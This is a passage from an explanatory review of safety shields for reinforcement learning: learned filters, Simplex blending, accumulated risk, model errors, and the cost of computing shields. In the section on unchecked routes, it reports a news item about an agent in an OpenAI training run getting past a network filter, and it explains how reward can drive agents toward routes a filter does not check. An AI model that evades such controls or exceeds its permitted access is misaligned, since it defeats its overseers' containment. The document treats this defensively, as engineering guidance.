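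The strongest case for FAITH comes from a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that walks while keeping every part of its body out of protected areas. The fixed baseline is about as simple as a humanoid's filter can be. It is a barrier filter that treats the robot as a circle of radius 0.4 metres and corrects its walking velocity. At its two most cautious settings, it kept 99.95 percent of episodes safe, the same as FAITH. FAITH's return was 2,365, about 8 percent higher than the 2,182 from the better of these two settings. At a looser setting, the fixed filter matched FAITH's return and kept 99.71 percent of episodes safe, with about 12 unsafe episodes out of 4,096 compared with FAITH's 2.

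Some of that gain may come from training the policy behind a filter rather than from the filter being learned. FAITH trains its walking policy behind its filter, while the barrier filter corrects a policy that trained without it. In the car task, FAITH's return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 when its policy trained without the filter. To separate the two effects, engineers would need to train a humanoid policy behind the barrier filter too. The reported spread for the humanoid is across episodes, so it doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

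In a harder version, where each episode starts with a strong push, FAITH kept 85.5 percent of episodes safe and the fixed filter kept 84.5 percent. If the episodes are independent, that difference has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it may be chance. FAITH also earned less reward, 80 against the filter's 115.5, because it sacrificed the robot's balance to protect the area. When the robot could not recover, FAITH made it fall away from the protected area. A filter that corrects only walking velocity cannot direct a fall this way. Zhang and colleagues also showed this behavior on a physical Unitree G1, but they report no failure rates from the hardware.

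### Robots with an opponent

*Turning Safety into Competence* tests a learned filter against a moving hazard. Two four-legged robots on a 5.2 by 3 metre field each try to cross the other's touchdown line. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The filter learned by training against an adversary that tried to make the robot fail.

The eight baselines were four learned safety methods, each tested alone and again with the same filter added after training. In the symmetric game, the robots trained behind the filter won 76.5 percent of games, compared with 56 percent for the best baseline. They avoided violations in 90 percent of games, slightly less often than the Lagrangian agents with the added filter (91.5 percent). The main gain was therefore in winning. One game in ten still included a violation, so training behind the filter did not guarantee safety.

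In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, adding the filter after training hurt one baseline, which had learned safety only because its training episodes ended at each violation. Its win rate dropped from 68.1 to 46 percent, and its safe rate barely changed, from 69.7 to 69.1 percent. The robots that trained behind the filter had a safe rate of 87.9 percent. The filter's protection therefore depended on the policy, unlike the protection from a correct fixed shield.

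None of the baselines used a hand-written filter. Under the rules, the robot approaching faster is at fault in a collision, so a filter that slowed the robot near its opponent and the edge of the field would have been worth testing. Such a filter would not have prevented falls, which depend on the whole body.

The robot also played against a person, with ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. It completed its task in 70 percent of rounds and avoided violations in 80 percent as attacker and 90 percent as defender. The CPO robot was safe in every defending round, but it moved passively across the field and never stopped the person from scoring. With only ten rounds per role, small differences mean little, but CPO never succeeded in either role, which is hard to attribute to luck.

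### A learned layer inside a fixed limit

A team can add a learned filter and keep its fixed shield. The policy proposes an action, the learned filter adjusts it, and the shield checks the result. The shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the learned filter, which counts as part of the untrusted learner. The shield goes last because a learned filter placed after it could turn a safe action into an unsafe one.

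Dalal and colleagues describe industrial systems in which a conservative controller already takes over when a reading reaches its limit. They suggest that the learned safety layer is valuable because it makes these costly takeovers rarer. Engineers can measure this effect by comparing the outer shield's intervention rate with and without the learned layer.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, apply the idea to Simplex. Sha himself is one of them. In place of an abrupt switch, their method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with the fallback's:

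executed action = (1 − w) × learner's action + w × fallback's action.

The weight w depends on the safety margin m, which runs from 1 deep inside the safe region to 0 at its boundary, and on a learned sharpness p:

w = (e^(p(1−m)) − 1)/(e^p − 1).

At a margin of m = 0.5, the fallback's weight w is 38 percent if p is 1 and 8 percent if p is 5. At the boundary, w is always 1, so the fallback has full control. The margin formula and the fallback are both fixed, so the learner decides only how early to start blending.

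Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with a barrier filter, a Lagrangian method, and a Simplex switch that uses the same kind of fallback and monitor as AutoSafe. The table gives average returns over five seeds, with the average number of violations in brackets.

| Task | Simplex switch | Barrier filter | Lagrangian | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 384.5 (0) | 448.2 (43.8) | 474.9 (99.2) | 477.7 (0) |
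| Blood glucose | −124.0 (0) | −143.4 (13.4) | −192.6 (23.6) | −131.2 (0) |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 (50) | 132.4 (876.6) | 0.0 (262,756) | 740.8 (0) |
| Quadruped | 1,880.5 (0.2) | 12.9 (17,502) | 17.9 (17,825) | 2,015.2 (0) |

The Simplex switch compares well with AutoSafe on three of the four tasks. The two tie on violations for cart-pole and glucose, and the switch earns a better return on glucose. On the quadruped, the difference in return is well within the spread between seeds. The gap is large only on the quadrotor, in both return and violations.

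Abrupt switching is a plausible cause of the quadrotor's poor return. When the fallback replaces the learner's action, the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention. In a cart-pole test, Cao and colleagues moved the target 0.1 or 0.2 metres away from the point where the fallback holds the cart. With abrupt switching, the number of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the learner's value estimates became unstable, while learning continued with blending.

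The quadrotor's 50 violations suggest that the fallback's recovery region did not match the simulated aircraft, because a Simplex switch should have no violations if its model is right. Switching earlier might have helped. Cao and colleagues report that a larger switching margin reduces violations and makes the agent more conservative, but the table has only one Simplex result per task, so it can't show that effect here. It also doesn't show whether penalizing each intervention, which usually helped Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor, would have improved learning with the switch in place.

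AutoSafe also trained a physical cart-pole in three runs, with a Raspberry Pi choosing actions 50 times a second. Unlike a predictive filter, AutoSafe does not solve an optimisation problem at each step.

### Learned error as a safety margin

A learned model can also output an uncertainty estimate, which a filter can use to set its margin. Suppose engineers chose a braking strength of 5 m/s² by hand, and a model trained on a few brake tests now estimates 5.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the filter subtracts three standard deviations, it uses 4.3 m/s², and the calculated stopping distance at 20 m/s grows from 40 metres to 46.5. More tests might reduce the standard deviation to 0.05. If the estimate stayed at 5.2, the distance would then be 39.6 metres, slightly less than the original 40.

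*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a complete shield on this principle. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose predictions come with a variance, which is larger where data is sparse. The shield predicts the states that would follow from the learner's next action and then up to N steps of a fixed linear backup controller. It computes an ellipsoid of likely states around each predicted state. It allows the action only if every ellipsoid stays clear of forbidden states and the last one fits inside a set where the backup is known to be safe. The ellipsoids are larger where the model has little data, so the shield blocks more actions there.

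The guarantee is probabilistic. If each step has a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the chance of a violation in a 1,000-step episode is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁴ = 10 percent. For a 200-step cart-pole episode, the limit would be 2 percent, which matches the 98 percent safety bound in the paper's results. The caption for those results, however, gives a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, which would make the bound 99.8 percent. The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process is well calibrated, that the ellipsoids describe the true spread of states, and that engineers supply a valid backup controller and safe set.

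The baselines included Bastani's rollout filter and a newer extension of it. Both received the exact equations of motion and ran without noise, which made their task easier. At the end of training, all three shields were safe in every test across ten environments. The learned model was therefore no safer than the fixed filters, but it did not need the equations of motion.

Neither the Gaussian-process agent nor the rollout agent consistently earned higher returns. In one obstacle task the Gaussian-process agent averaged 22.9 and the rollout agent −1.8, while in a cart-pole task with a target velocity the averages were 30.7 and 43.2. The filter may not explain these gaps, because the agents also learned differently, with the Gaussian-process agent practising inside its own model. The Lagrangian baseline often earned the highest return, but in four of the ten environments its final policies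 broke the rule in 100% of episodes, after rounding.

In the largest task, controlling a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, the shield used the backup controller's action on every step, and the robot earned exactly 1,000 points, the maximum for staying upright. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the size of its verified safe set, which better predictions alone would not enlarge.

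They also report temporary violations early in training, before the model was calibrated. A hand-set margin could cover this period. In the car example, the filter would use the longer of the learned and original stopping distances, so it would start at the learned 46.5 metres and never go below the original 40. The learned estimate could then only make the filter stricter. If it could also reduce the distance to 39.6 metres, the car's safety would depend on that estimate.

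For camera-based filters, *When World Models Lie* (2026) widens the margin while the robot is running. It compares each latent state the world model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new image, and uses the size of recent errors to set a range of possible states. The filter evaluates an action by the worst value in that range, so it becomes more conservative after the model's predictions have been wrong. The method can respond only to errors that appear in this comparison. If neither the prediction nor the image contains any information about heat, the two states can match exactly while a pan overheats.

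## How can a shield pass inspection and still let harm through?

The water tank can still overflow after an engineer has read every row of its table, tested the limits and replayed the log. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification ("Did we build the system right?") from validation ("Did we build the right system?"). Reading and testing a shield is mostly verification. It can reveal a coding error, a gap between two checks, or a risk limit that holds for each step but not for the whole run. But it can't reveal that the valve lets in more water than the model assumes, or that nobody thought to forbid a particular harm. To find those faults, engineers have to measure the real system and talk to people who know how it goes wrong.

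### Errors in the code and between the checks

Reading a shield's rules doesn't reveal some coding errors, because the rules themselves are correct. Suppose a new distance sensor reports feet, while the car's braking filter expects metres. When an obstacle is 50 feet away, or about 15 metres, the filter treats the distance as 50 metres. It lets a car moving at 20 m/s continue, although the car needs 40 metres to stop. Replaying the log doesn't reveal the error, because the log contains the same wrong number. Engineers can catch it by testing the whole chain. They can park the car in front of a wall, measure the distance with a tape, and compare it with the number that reaches the filter.

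A filter that simulates a path can also miss a violation between two of the points it checks. Hobbs and colleagues note that checking a finite number of points does not strictly prove that the system stays within its limits between those points, though it is good enough for most practical purposes. For example, a drone that flies at 10 m/s with a check every half second covers 5 metres between checks, so it can cross a forbidden strip 3 metres wide without any check falling inside it. Engineers can check more often or enlarge the forbidden area. If they add 2.5 metres to each side of the strip, at least one check during any crossing falls inside the enlarged area.

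Delay has a similar effect. Suppose the car's distance reading is 0.2 seconds old when the filter uses it. At 20 m/s, the car is 4 metres closer to the obstacle than the reading indicates. If the reading is 43 metres, the filter lets the car hold its speed, since that requires only 42 metres. But the true gap is 39 metres, so the car can no longer stop in time. The filter brakes at the next step, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s.

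To fix this, the shield should subtract the distance the car could cover during the longest possible delay, and brake if a reading is older than that. An inspector can see from the formula whether it allows for delay, but only measurements on the real hardware can show how long the delay gets. Those measurements need to capture the longest delay, not the average.

### Starting from a state that is already lost

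Every proof of a shield's safety assumes that the system starts inside the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, so it breaks no rule yet, but braking at 5 m/s², it would need about 200 metres to stop.

Nobody would start a test there, but the same thing can happen when engineers switch on a shield during operation. Suppose a technician opens the tank's valve by hand at 96 litres and turns on the shield a second later. The valve has to stay open for two more seconds, so the level can reach 102 litres. The shield came on too late to block the action that caused the overflow, and it has no safe action left.

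A start-up check prevents this by keeping the learner disconnected until the current state, including how long the valve has held its position, is in the safe set. Although the check is simple to write, designers can easily forget it because the shield's table has no row for it.

A system can also leave the safe set while it is running, for example when someone pushes a robot. Some safe sets are so thin that the slightest disturbance pushes the system out. A spacecraft's fallback might be a set of exact orbits, which the spacecraft leaves as soon as it drifts. Hobbs and colleagues recommend using either a fallback controller that steers the system back towards the set or a larger set around the original.

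For states outside the safe set, Könighofer and colleagues advise defining a fallback in advance, such as braking, landing, or allowing only the safest action available. This can limit the damage, but the original guarantee no longer applies, so engineers should log how often the shield uses the fallback. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the problem with a shield that had a risk limit of 5 percent over the next 100 steps. In a simulated task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, most of the time no action met that limit, so the shield allowed the actions closest to the safest one instead. The final policies had an average 8.3 percent chance of an unsafe episode, although someone who read only the configuration would have expected 5 percent or less.

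### Small risks that add up

In the four-step example from Könighofer and colleagues, the shield allows the risky action B every time, because the agent could still take the harmless action A from then on. The shield keeps to its 10 percent limit at each step but exceeds it over the whole run. The review discusses three ways to handle this:

| Rule | What the agent may do | Highest risk over four steps | Drawback |
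|---|---|---|---|
| Count only future risk | Take B at every step | 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34% | Can exceed the limit |
| Also count risks already taken | Take B once | 10% | Tends to be cautious and is hard to compute |
| Never allow B | Take only A | 0% | In other models, can leave no action at all |

The review favors counting only future risk, because a shield that also counts past risks blocks actions over dangers the agent has already survived. This is a fair point for a single drone, since surviving one gust doesn't make the next more dangerous.

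But if an operator sends out 1,000 drones and each takes B whenever the shield allows it, about 344 crash when the shield counts only future risk, and about 100 when it counts past risks too. If the specification is supposed to limit the accident rate, the shield has to count past risks.

Splitting the limit equally between the steps is simple, but it rules out B entirely. To keep the total at 10 percent over four steps, each step may carry a risk of at most 2.6 percent, and B always exceeds that. A running budget is more flexible because the agent can use the whole 10 percent on one step. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) includes a "remaining safety budget" in the state of its shielded environment, along with the history of earlier steps. A shield that keeps such a record is harder to read than a plain table, since the actions it allows in the same situation can change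 depending on what the agent did before.

A short lookahead can also hide risk. In one task from *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding*, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but can make the agent slip into an unsafe state. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policies took the dangerous road and had a 40.1 percent chance of an unsafe episode. With 100 steps or more, they took the safe road and the chance fell to zero. Most of the danger probably comes late on the road, when the agent can no longer turn back, because a constant risk that added up to 40 percent over 100 steps would exceed the 5 percent limit after about 10.

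In another task, the agent had to visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut the chance of an unsafe episode from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, but it also lowered the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

To find accumulated risk before deployment, inspectors need to calculate the highest total risk for an agent that always takes the most dangerous action the shield allows. The calculation should cover the full mission, even if the shield looks only a few steps ahead. Reading the table row by row won't reveal this risk, because each row respects the limit.

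### When the model is wrong

Suppose the tank's inflow is 2.5 litres a second instead of the 2 litres in the model. The shield allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and after three seconds the level can reach 93 + 3 × 2.5 = 100.5 litres. The tank overflows even though the agent and the shield have both followed every rule.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the system can break the safety rule only after the environment departs from the model, and the shield provides no guarantees from then on. An inflow that the model rules out is one such departure. It sends the game to its "paradise" state, which counts as a win even if the real tank floods.

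Worst-case reasoning doesn't remove this problem. Könighofer and colleagues treat a second drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so their shield works against every move the model allows that drone. If the model lets it fly only one cell at a time and the real drone flies two, the guarantee fails.

**Wider margins** are the simplest remedy. If engineers assume an inflow of 2.5 litres a second, the limit for opening the valve drops from 93 litres to 91. The tank loses a little usable capacity, and the shield remains a four-row table. But a margin covers only errors no larger than the engineers allowed for. With an inflow of 3.5 litres a second, the level could still reach 101.5 litres.

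**Monitoring** compares the system with the model while it runs. In the model, the level never rises by more than 2 litres a second. Suppose the valve opens at 93 litres, the true inflow is 2.5 litres a second, and the gauge rounds down to whole litres. The gauge shows 95 after one second, which fits the model. After two seconds it shows 98, a rise of 3 litres, so the monitor raises an alarm with one second left before the overflow. The valve rule requires the valve to stay open for that second, so the alarm only helps if engineers have decided beforehand that a flood is worse than some wear on the valve.

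The error can also go unnoticed for months if engineers monitor only the water level. While people are drawing 1 litre of hot water a second, an inflow of 2.5 litres a second raises the level by only 1.5 litres a second, which is well within what the model allows. The error shows in the level only when little or no water is flowing out. A flow meter on the inlet would detect it the first time the valve opened, whatever the level. Where possible, engineers should check an assumption directly instead of waiting for the effects of its failure.

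**Repair** goes further and changes the shield when an assumption fails. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump. The pump has to run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules conflict and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

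Their system checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, it takes these steps:

1. It pauses the agent.
2. It weakens the assumption until it fits what has just happened.
3. It checks whether any controller could still keep all the safety rules and goals.
4. If none could, it weakens those too.
5. It builds a new shield and lets the agent continue.

For the mine, the repaired rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane.

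Georgescu and colleagues trained deep Q-network agents with ten random seeds, then tested them in a mine where high water and methane could coincide. A fixed shield that enforced both rules, but let the agent's action through when the rules conflicted, had a success rate of 100 percent in training and zero in the test. The repairing shield's success rate was 100 percent in both. Two constrained learning methods, CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO, also fell from 100 percent in training to about 1 percent in the test.

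"Success" here means following the repaired rules, which no longer require pumping while there is methane, so a score of 100 percent doesn't mean the water stayed low. Likewise, the theorem behind the method guarantees that the new shield allows at least one action from the current state, but that action may be allowed only because the repair dropped a requirement.

The other test used the Atari game *Seaquest*, where oxygen began to run out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and gave up on some depths the submarine could no longer reach safely. A fixed shield that already had the correct oxygen model also succeeded in every test, but repair doesn't require anyone to know about the change in advance.

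Repair suits a readable baseline better than most adaptive methods do, because it expresses each change as a logical rule that a person can check. But it starts only after an assumption has failed, and the system must be able to wait for a new shield, which a pump may be able to do but a car moving at 20 m/s can't. Someone must also decide beforehand which rules the program may weaken, because weakening the methane rule instead of the pumping rule would have made the mine far more dangerous.

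**Updating the probabilities** is another option when engineers know what can happen but not how often. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding* estimates a range for each probability from the agent's experience. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, a cautious shield uses the higher figure and blocks the action. More data narrows the range, so the shield may allow the action later.

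More frequent shield updates did not always make the agents safer. In the aircraft task, the final policies had a 12.9 percent chance of an unsafe episode when the shield changed every 250 episodes and 7.0 percent when it changed every 2,000. In the gravity task, more frequent updates were safer, with a 0.0 percent chance at 250 episodes and 8.2 percent at 2,000. A cautious shield could also keep an agent off safer routes. In the aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early and used it often, which narrowed the ranges for that route. Safer routes still had wide ranges because the agent had rarely tried them, so the shield kept it on the mediocre one.

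The method also has two gaps. First, during training, the agent takes a random action on 5 percent of steps, and the shield doesn't stop these actions even when it would normally block them. Second, the list of possible outcomes is fixed. The shield can learn how often the wind pushes a drone one cell east, but if the list omits a two-cell push, the shield can't learn from data that one is possible.

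### Harms that nobody wrote down

A shield blocks only the harms in its specification. The car's braking filter keeps the car from hitting what is in front of it. On a busy road, full braking could cause another driver to rear-end the car, even though the filter worked exactly as specified.

The designers of the F-16's ground collision system dealt with this problem by ranking their requirements. Hobbs and colleagues list them in order as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, so the system's main purpose comes last. The automatic pull-up must not start while the aircraft is refuelling in the air or landing, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The engineers could not derive these exceptions from the rule "do not hit the ground" and had to know how pilots use the aircraft.

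Simplifying a model can remove details needed to predict a harm. To keep models small, Könighofer and colleagues suggest leaving out features that don't affect safety, possibly including temperature for the drone. This is reasonable if the only danger is flying into a building. But if cold weather drains the battery and the drone falls on someone, temperature does affect safety, and the shield has no variable for it.

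Software can detect requirements that contradict each other, which sometimes exposes a missing assumption. When Georgescu and colleagues added a rule that high water must eventually clear, no controller could satisfy the specification, because methane might stay in the mine forever and keep the pump off. They had to add the assumption that the methane sometimes disappears for two steps in a row. If they had forgotten the methane rule, the check would have reported no problem and the software would have produced a shield, because leaving out that rule makes the specification easier to satisfy.

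The best protection is to ask the people who operate the system to go through each fallback and describe situations in which it would be the wrong action. Near misses also help, because they can reveal a harm before it happens. When someone finds a new harm, engineers should add it to the specification and recompute the shield, because patching the finished table could leave a state with no allowed action.

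### A correct check on the wrong object

Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of a state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, and its camera software mistakes a parked lorry for an overhead sign and reports a clear road for 200 metres. The filter subtracts the 40-metre stopping distance, gets a margin of 160 metres, and lets the car accelerate.

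A filter can handle small measurement errors with a safety margin. If the distance reading can be wrong by up to 3 metres, the filter can subtract 3 metres from it. But no practical margin makes up for a lorry that is missing from the data.

Hobbs and colleagues describe checks on the data itself. Software can look for missing heartbeat signals, which components send regularly to show they are working, and for readings outside a reasonable range. The F-16 needs such checks because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the recovery system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

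A useful check for the car is that the gap to a stationary obstacle can't jump from 43 metres to 200 in a tenth of a second. This catches a lorry that the camera detects and then loses, but not one that it never detects, so the car also needs a different kind of sensor, such as radar.

Another reply is to include sensor failures in the model. Könighofer and colleagues argue that ignoring them is too optimistic, while assuming that sensors always fail is too pessimistic to be useful, so they suggest giving failures a probability. That probability has to come from tests on real objects in the conditions where the car will drive. If the tests are done on clear days and the car drives in fog, the shield's model will be wrong again.

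### Routes the filter doesn't cover

A filter can block only the actions it checks. If a robot's filter checks only the commands to its wheels, its arm can still hit someone. If the tank's agent also gains control of a second inlet, water from that inlet can overflow the tank even while the shield keeps the main valve closed.

Network controls can have the same weakness. Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent in a training run got past a network filter.

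Learning makes such gaps more serious. A conventional controller uses only the outputs its programmers chose, while a reinforcement-learning agent tries many actions and repeats those that earn reward. If an unchecked route earns more reward than the checked one, enough training may lead the agent to it, even if the agent doesn't represent the filter as an obstacle.

Reading the filter's rules won't reveal an unchecked route, because the route isn't in them. Engineers have to examine the system around the filter, list everything the agent can affect, and disconnect whatever the task doesn't need. All remaining outputs should pass through the filter. Engineers can then test the setup in a simulator or an isolated system by setting the filter to refuse every command and letting the agent run. If the agent can still change anything outside its own software, it has an unchecked route.

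## When is a simple shield too restrictive or too hard to compute?

Most fixes for a shield that lets harm through also make it stricter. The hot-water tank lost only a little capacity to its wider margin, but other systems lose much more. A shield built on a worst-case model can block the only short route to the goal because of a rare gust. A system can also have too many variables for anyone to compute an exact shield.

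### The price of ruling out every risk

A shield with absolute guarantees does not distinguish between likely and unlikely events. In their review, Könighofer and colleagues show the possible drawback with a simulated drone that must deliver a package without hitting a building. Each cell of the map has its own wind direction, and the wind has a 5 percent chance of pushing the drone that way. They trained one agent without a shield and others with probabilistic shields that looked 20 steps ahead and allowed a risk of 0, 3 or 5 percent.

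The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest path, which carried a fairly high risk of a crash. With shields that tolerated 3 or 5 percent risk, the agents still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. The zero-risk shield blocked that route, so the agent had to fly all the way around and earned a lower reward. Both tolerant shields led to faster learning and higher reward than the zero-risk shield or no shield. Violations during training fell as the risk limit got stricter.

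The detour follows from the crash probabilities. When the wind blows towards a wall, a drone right beside the wall has a 5 percent chance of crashing on its next move. If one free cell separates the drone from the wall, a crash takes two gusts in a row, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent. A 3 percent shield blocks the first position and allows the second. A zero-risk shield blocks both if no move is certain to take the drone away from the wall.

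A tolerant shield also needs a limited lookahead. If every step carries an unavoidable 0.1 percent chance of disaster, the total risk is about 2 percent over 20 steps, 63 percent over 1,000, and almost 100 percent over 10,000. A shield with unlimited lookahead would therefore have to block every action. The review suggests setting the lookahead to the length of the mission, the expected battery life, or the time that a safety procedure takes. The risk limit still applies to each decision, not to the whole flight.

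A worst-case shield does not always reduce performance. In another of the review's demonstrations, the shield was designed as if a second drone were actively trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed to reach a similar reward. The map presumably left enough room to keep clear of the other drone. How much a worst-case shield lowers performance therefore depends on whether the good routes pass close to the danger, and a team can test this by training agents behind shields with different limits, as the review did.

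Engineers can tolerate a small risk only if they know how small it is. Without wind measurements, they can't justify the 5 percent figure, and the worst-case model is the safer choice. The review also mentions shields that relax their limit as the agent becomes more proficient, but such a shield is no longer a fixed baseline.

### Braking too often

A shield can make a robot unpleasant to work with even if it blocks no good routes. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) point out in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that sudden braking causes discomfort and wear, and that a robot can take a long time to recover from a full stop. Oh and colleagues cite control studies in which a policy trained without its filter kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter's repeated overrides made the system oscillate. Even a policy trained with its filter may brake hard if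 the reward doesn't account for comfort or wear.

In the method of Thumm and colleagues, the agent chooses an action that lasts for several control steps, while the shield checks every step. An action can therefore start safely and trigger an emergency stop halfway through. To avoid this, the method changes the agent's action before the shield has to step in.

The braking car shows how this happens. Suppose the learner chooses an action every half second, the shield checks every tenth of a second, and the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a 48-metre gap. If the learner chooses to hold its speed, the shield allows four steps, which reduce the gap to 40 metres, and then brakes fully on the fifth. A check of the whole half second would have found the problem at the start, because holding the speed would leave only 38 metres, too little to stop in. Braking gently at 1 m/s² for that half second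 would still have left enough room to stop.

Thumm and colleagues add such a check of the whole action, followed by an emergency stop. If it fails, they try one of two remedies:

- **Proactive replacement** draws random actions until one passes the check.
- **Proactive projection** looks for a safe target position close to where the original action would have taken the robot.

If neither finds an acceptable action within a set number of attempts, the robot takes a neutral action, such as not moving. The original shield keeps running, so a mistake in the added step can cause an extra intervention but not a collision.

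Thumm and colleagues simulated a robot arm working near a person. The shield alone intervened on 2.5 percent of steps, and on up to 7.5 percent early in training. Adding either replacement or projection cut the rate to about 0.25 percent, or from about ten interventions to one in a 400-step episode. Replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. On a small wheeled robot, though, random replacement often failed to find an acceptable action, and projection worked much better. The researchers also ran the agents on a physical arm and describe smoother movements, but they don't report an intervention rate for it.

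Penalising interventions, which Krasowski and colleagues recommend, needs no extra check but was hard to tune here. In one of the wheeled robot's tasks, a penalty of 0.01 did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield so strongly that its performance collapsed. A constrained learning method that limited the number of interventions also failed to find a good policy for the arm.

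That constrained method helped with a rule the shield couldn't enforce. The wheeled robot had to press the correct button, but a button could become the wrong one at the moment of contact. A robot stopped on a button could therefore still be breaking the rule, so stopping was no longer a safe fallback. Thumm and colleagues left the buttons out of the shield, and the constrained method greatly reduced wrong presses.

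### How a table outgrows the computer

The tank's shield covers 600 combinations of level and valve history. Each further variable multiplies the number of combinations instead of adding to it. If engineers divide every variable's range into equal cells, the totals are:

| State variables | 10 cells per variable | 100 cells per variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 100 million |
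| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 12 | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ |

The braking car needs two variables, gap and speed. A drone that can move and turn freely needs about twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rotation rate. Even a table for six variables, with each divided into 100 intervals, takes a terabyte at one byte per entry. The backward search would also have to cover all one trillion states, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the model.

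According to Könighofer and colleagues, current shielding methods can handle models with billions of states. If each variable is divided into 100 cells, that allows four variables, or perhaps five.

Larger cells save memory but make the shield stricter, because it has to treat every state in a cell like the worst one. Suppose the car's cells are 10 metres long and 5 m/s wide. A car at 16 m/s with a 49-metre gap could stop with more than 23 metres to spare, but it shares a cell with a car at 20 m/s and a 40-metre gap, which has no margin left. The shield therefore has to restrict both cars equally. Engineers can often reduce over-caution by accepting more computation, or reduce computation by accepting more caution.

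The car's braking formula and Bastani's rollout filter don't need the table. Learned filters replace it with a neural network, which gives up the exact guarantee.

An easier remedy is to leave out of the shield's model anything that doesn't affect safety. The review gives the drone's destination as an example. On a map of 36 cells, a model that also recorded the destination would have 36 × 36 = 1,296 combinations of position and destination. The walls are in the same place wherever the package is going, so the shield needs only the 36 positions. The learner still sees the destination and uses it to choose a route. This is why engineers can sometimes compute a shield for a task whose best policy is far too hard to compute. As the cold-weather battery example showed, leaving out a variable is safe only if it has no effect on danger.

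### Computing the shield on the way

A robot visits only a small fraction of the states in a full table. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) therefore compute the shield while the system runs, and only for states it could soon reach.

Their method suits agents that have time between decisions. A service robot in a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. While the robot travels, the software builds a small model of every situation the robot might find there, including all the places other agents could have moved to. It then calculates the risk of each available turn over a fixed number of steps, so the shield has determined which turns to block by the time the robot arrives. If another agent makes its choice before then, the software can update the result.

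They tested this on a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which each player steers a growing snake through corridors and tries to avoid collisions. In 200 shield computations, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. Looking 20 steps ahead took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. The time grew exponentially with the horizon, and the average exceeded 10 seconds near 30 steps. An earlier full table for a similar game took about 6 hours to compute with a horizon of only 10 steps. This comparison is only a rough guide to the time saved, because the games differed and the table covered every decision in advance.

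The method's computation time has no upper bound, so the robot must be able to wait if it reaches the junction before the calculation finishes. A robot in a corridor can wait, but a car at 20 m/s covers 20 metres during a one-second calculation. The method also becomes impractical if the agent has to decide at every step, because it then has little time to calculate and the small model grows quickly.

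Its main rule for blocking actions allows an action if δ times its risk is no greater than the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, the agent may take up to twice the lowest available risk, so the limit is 4 percent if the safest turn has a 2 percent risk, and 80 percent if the safest turn has a 40 percent risk. This rule always leaves the agent at least one action, but it doesn't cap the risk. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues also describe a fixed limit, with the safest action as the fallback when no action meets it. A shielded baseline should normally use that version.

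An online shield has no finished table, so people can't check beforehand which actions it allows in each state. They can still read the model, the horizon and the limit, and they can replay a logged decision if the log includes the positions of the other agents.

### When the shield can't see the whole state

All of these shields look up the current state, so that state must be known. In Thumm and colleagues' wheeled-robot experiments, one obstacle could hide another from the robot's laser sensor. The researchers gave the shield the exact positions of all obstacles, because allowing for hidden ones would have made it more restrictive. A simulator can supply those positions, but a physical robot has only its sensors to locate obstacles.

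Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compute a shield that keeps a list of all the states that fit the agent's past actions and observations. After each action, the shield finds every state that could follow from those on the list, then removes the ones that don't match the new observation. It allows an action only if the agent could still stay safe afterwards, whichever list results.

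Suppose a robot starts in cell 2 of a corridor and there is a pit in cell 7. Each move takes it one or two cells forward, and it can always stay where it is. After two moves, it could be in cell 4, 5 or 6. Another move from cell 5 or 6 could end in the pit, so the shield blocks it, even though the robot may be in cell 4, where moving is safe. If a beacon shows that the robot is in cell 4, the shield can allow the move. A better sensor can therefore make a shield more permissive without weakening its guarantee.

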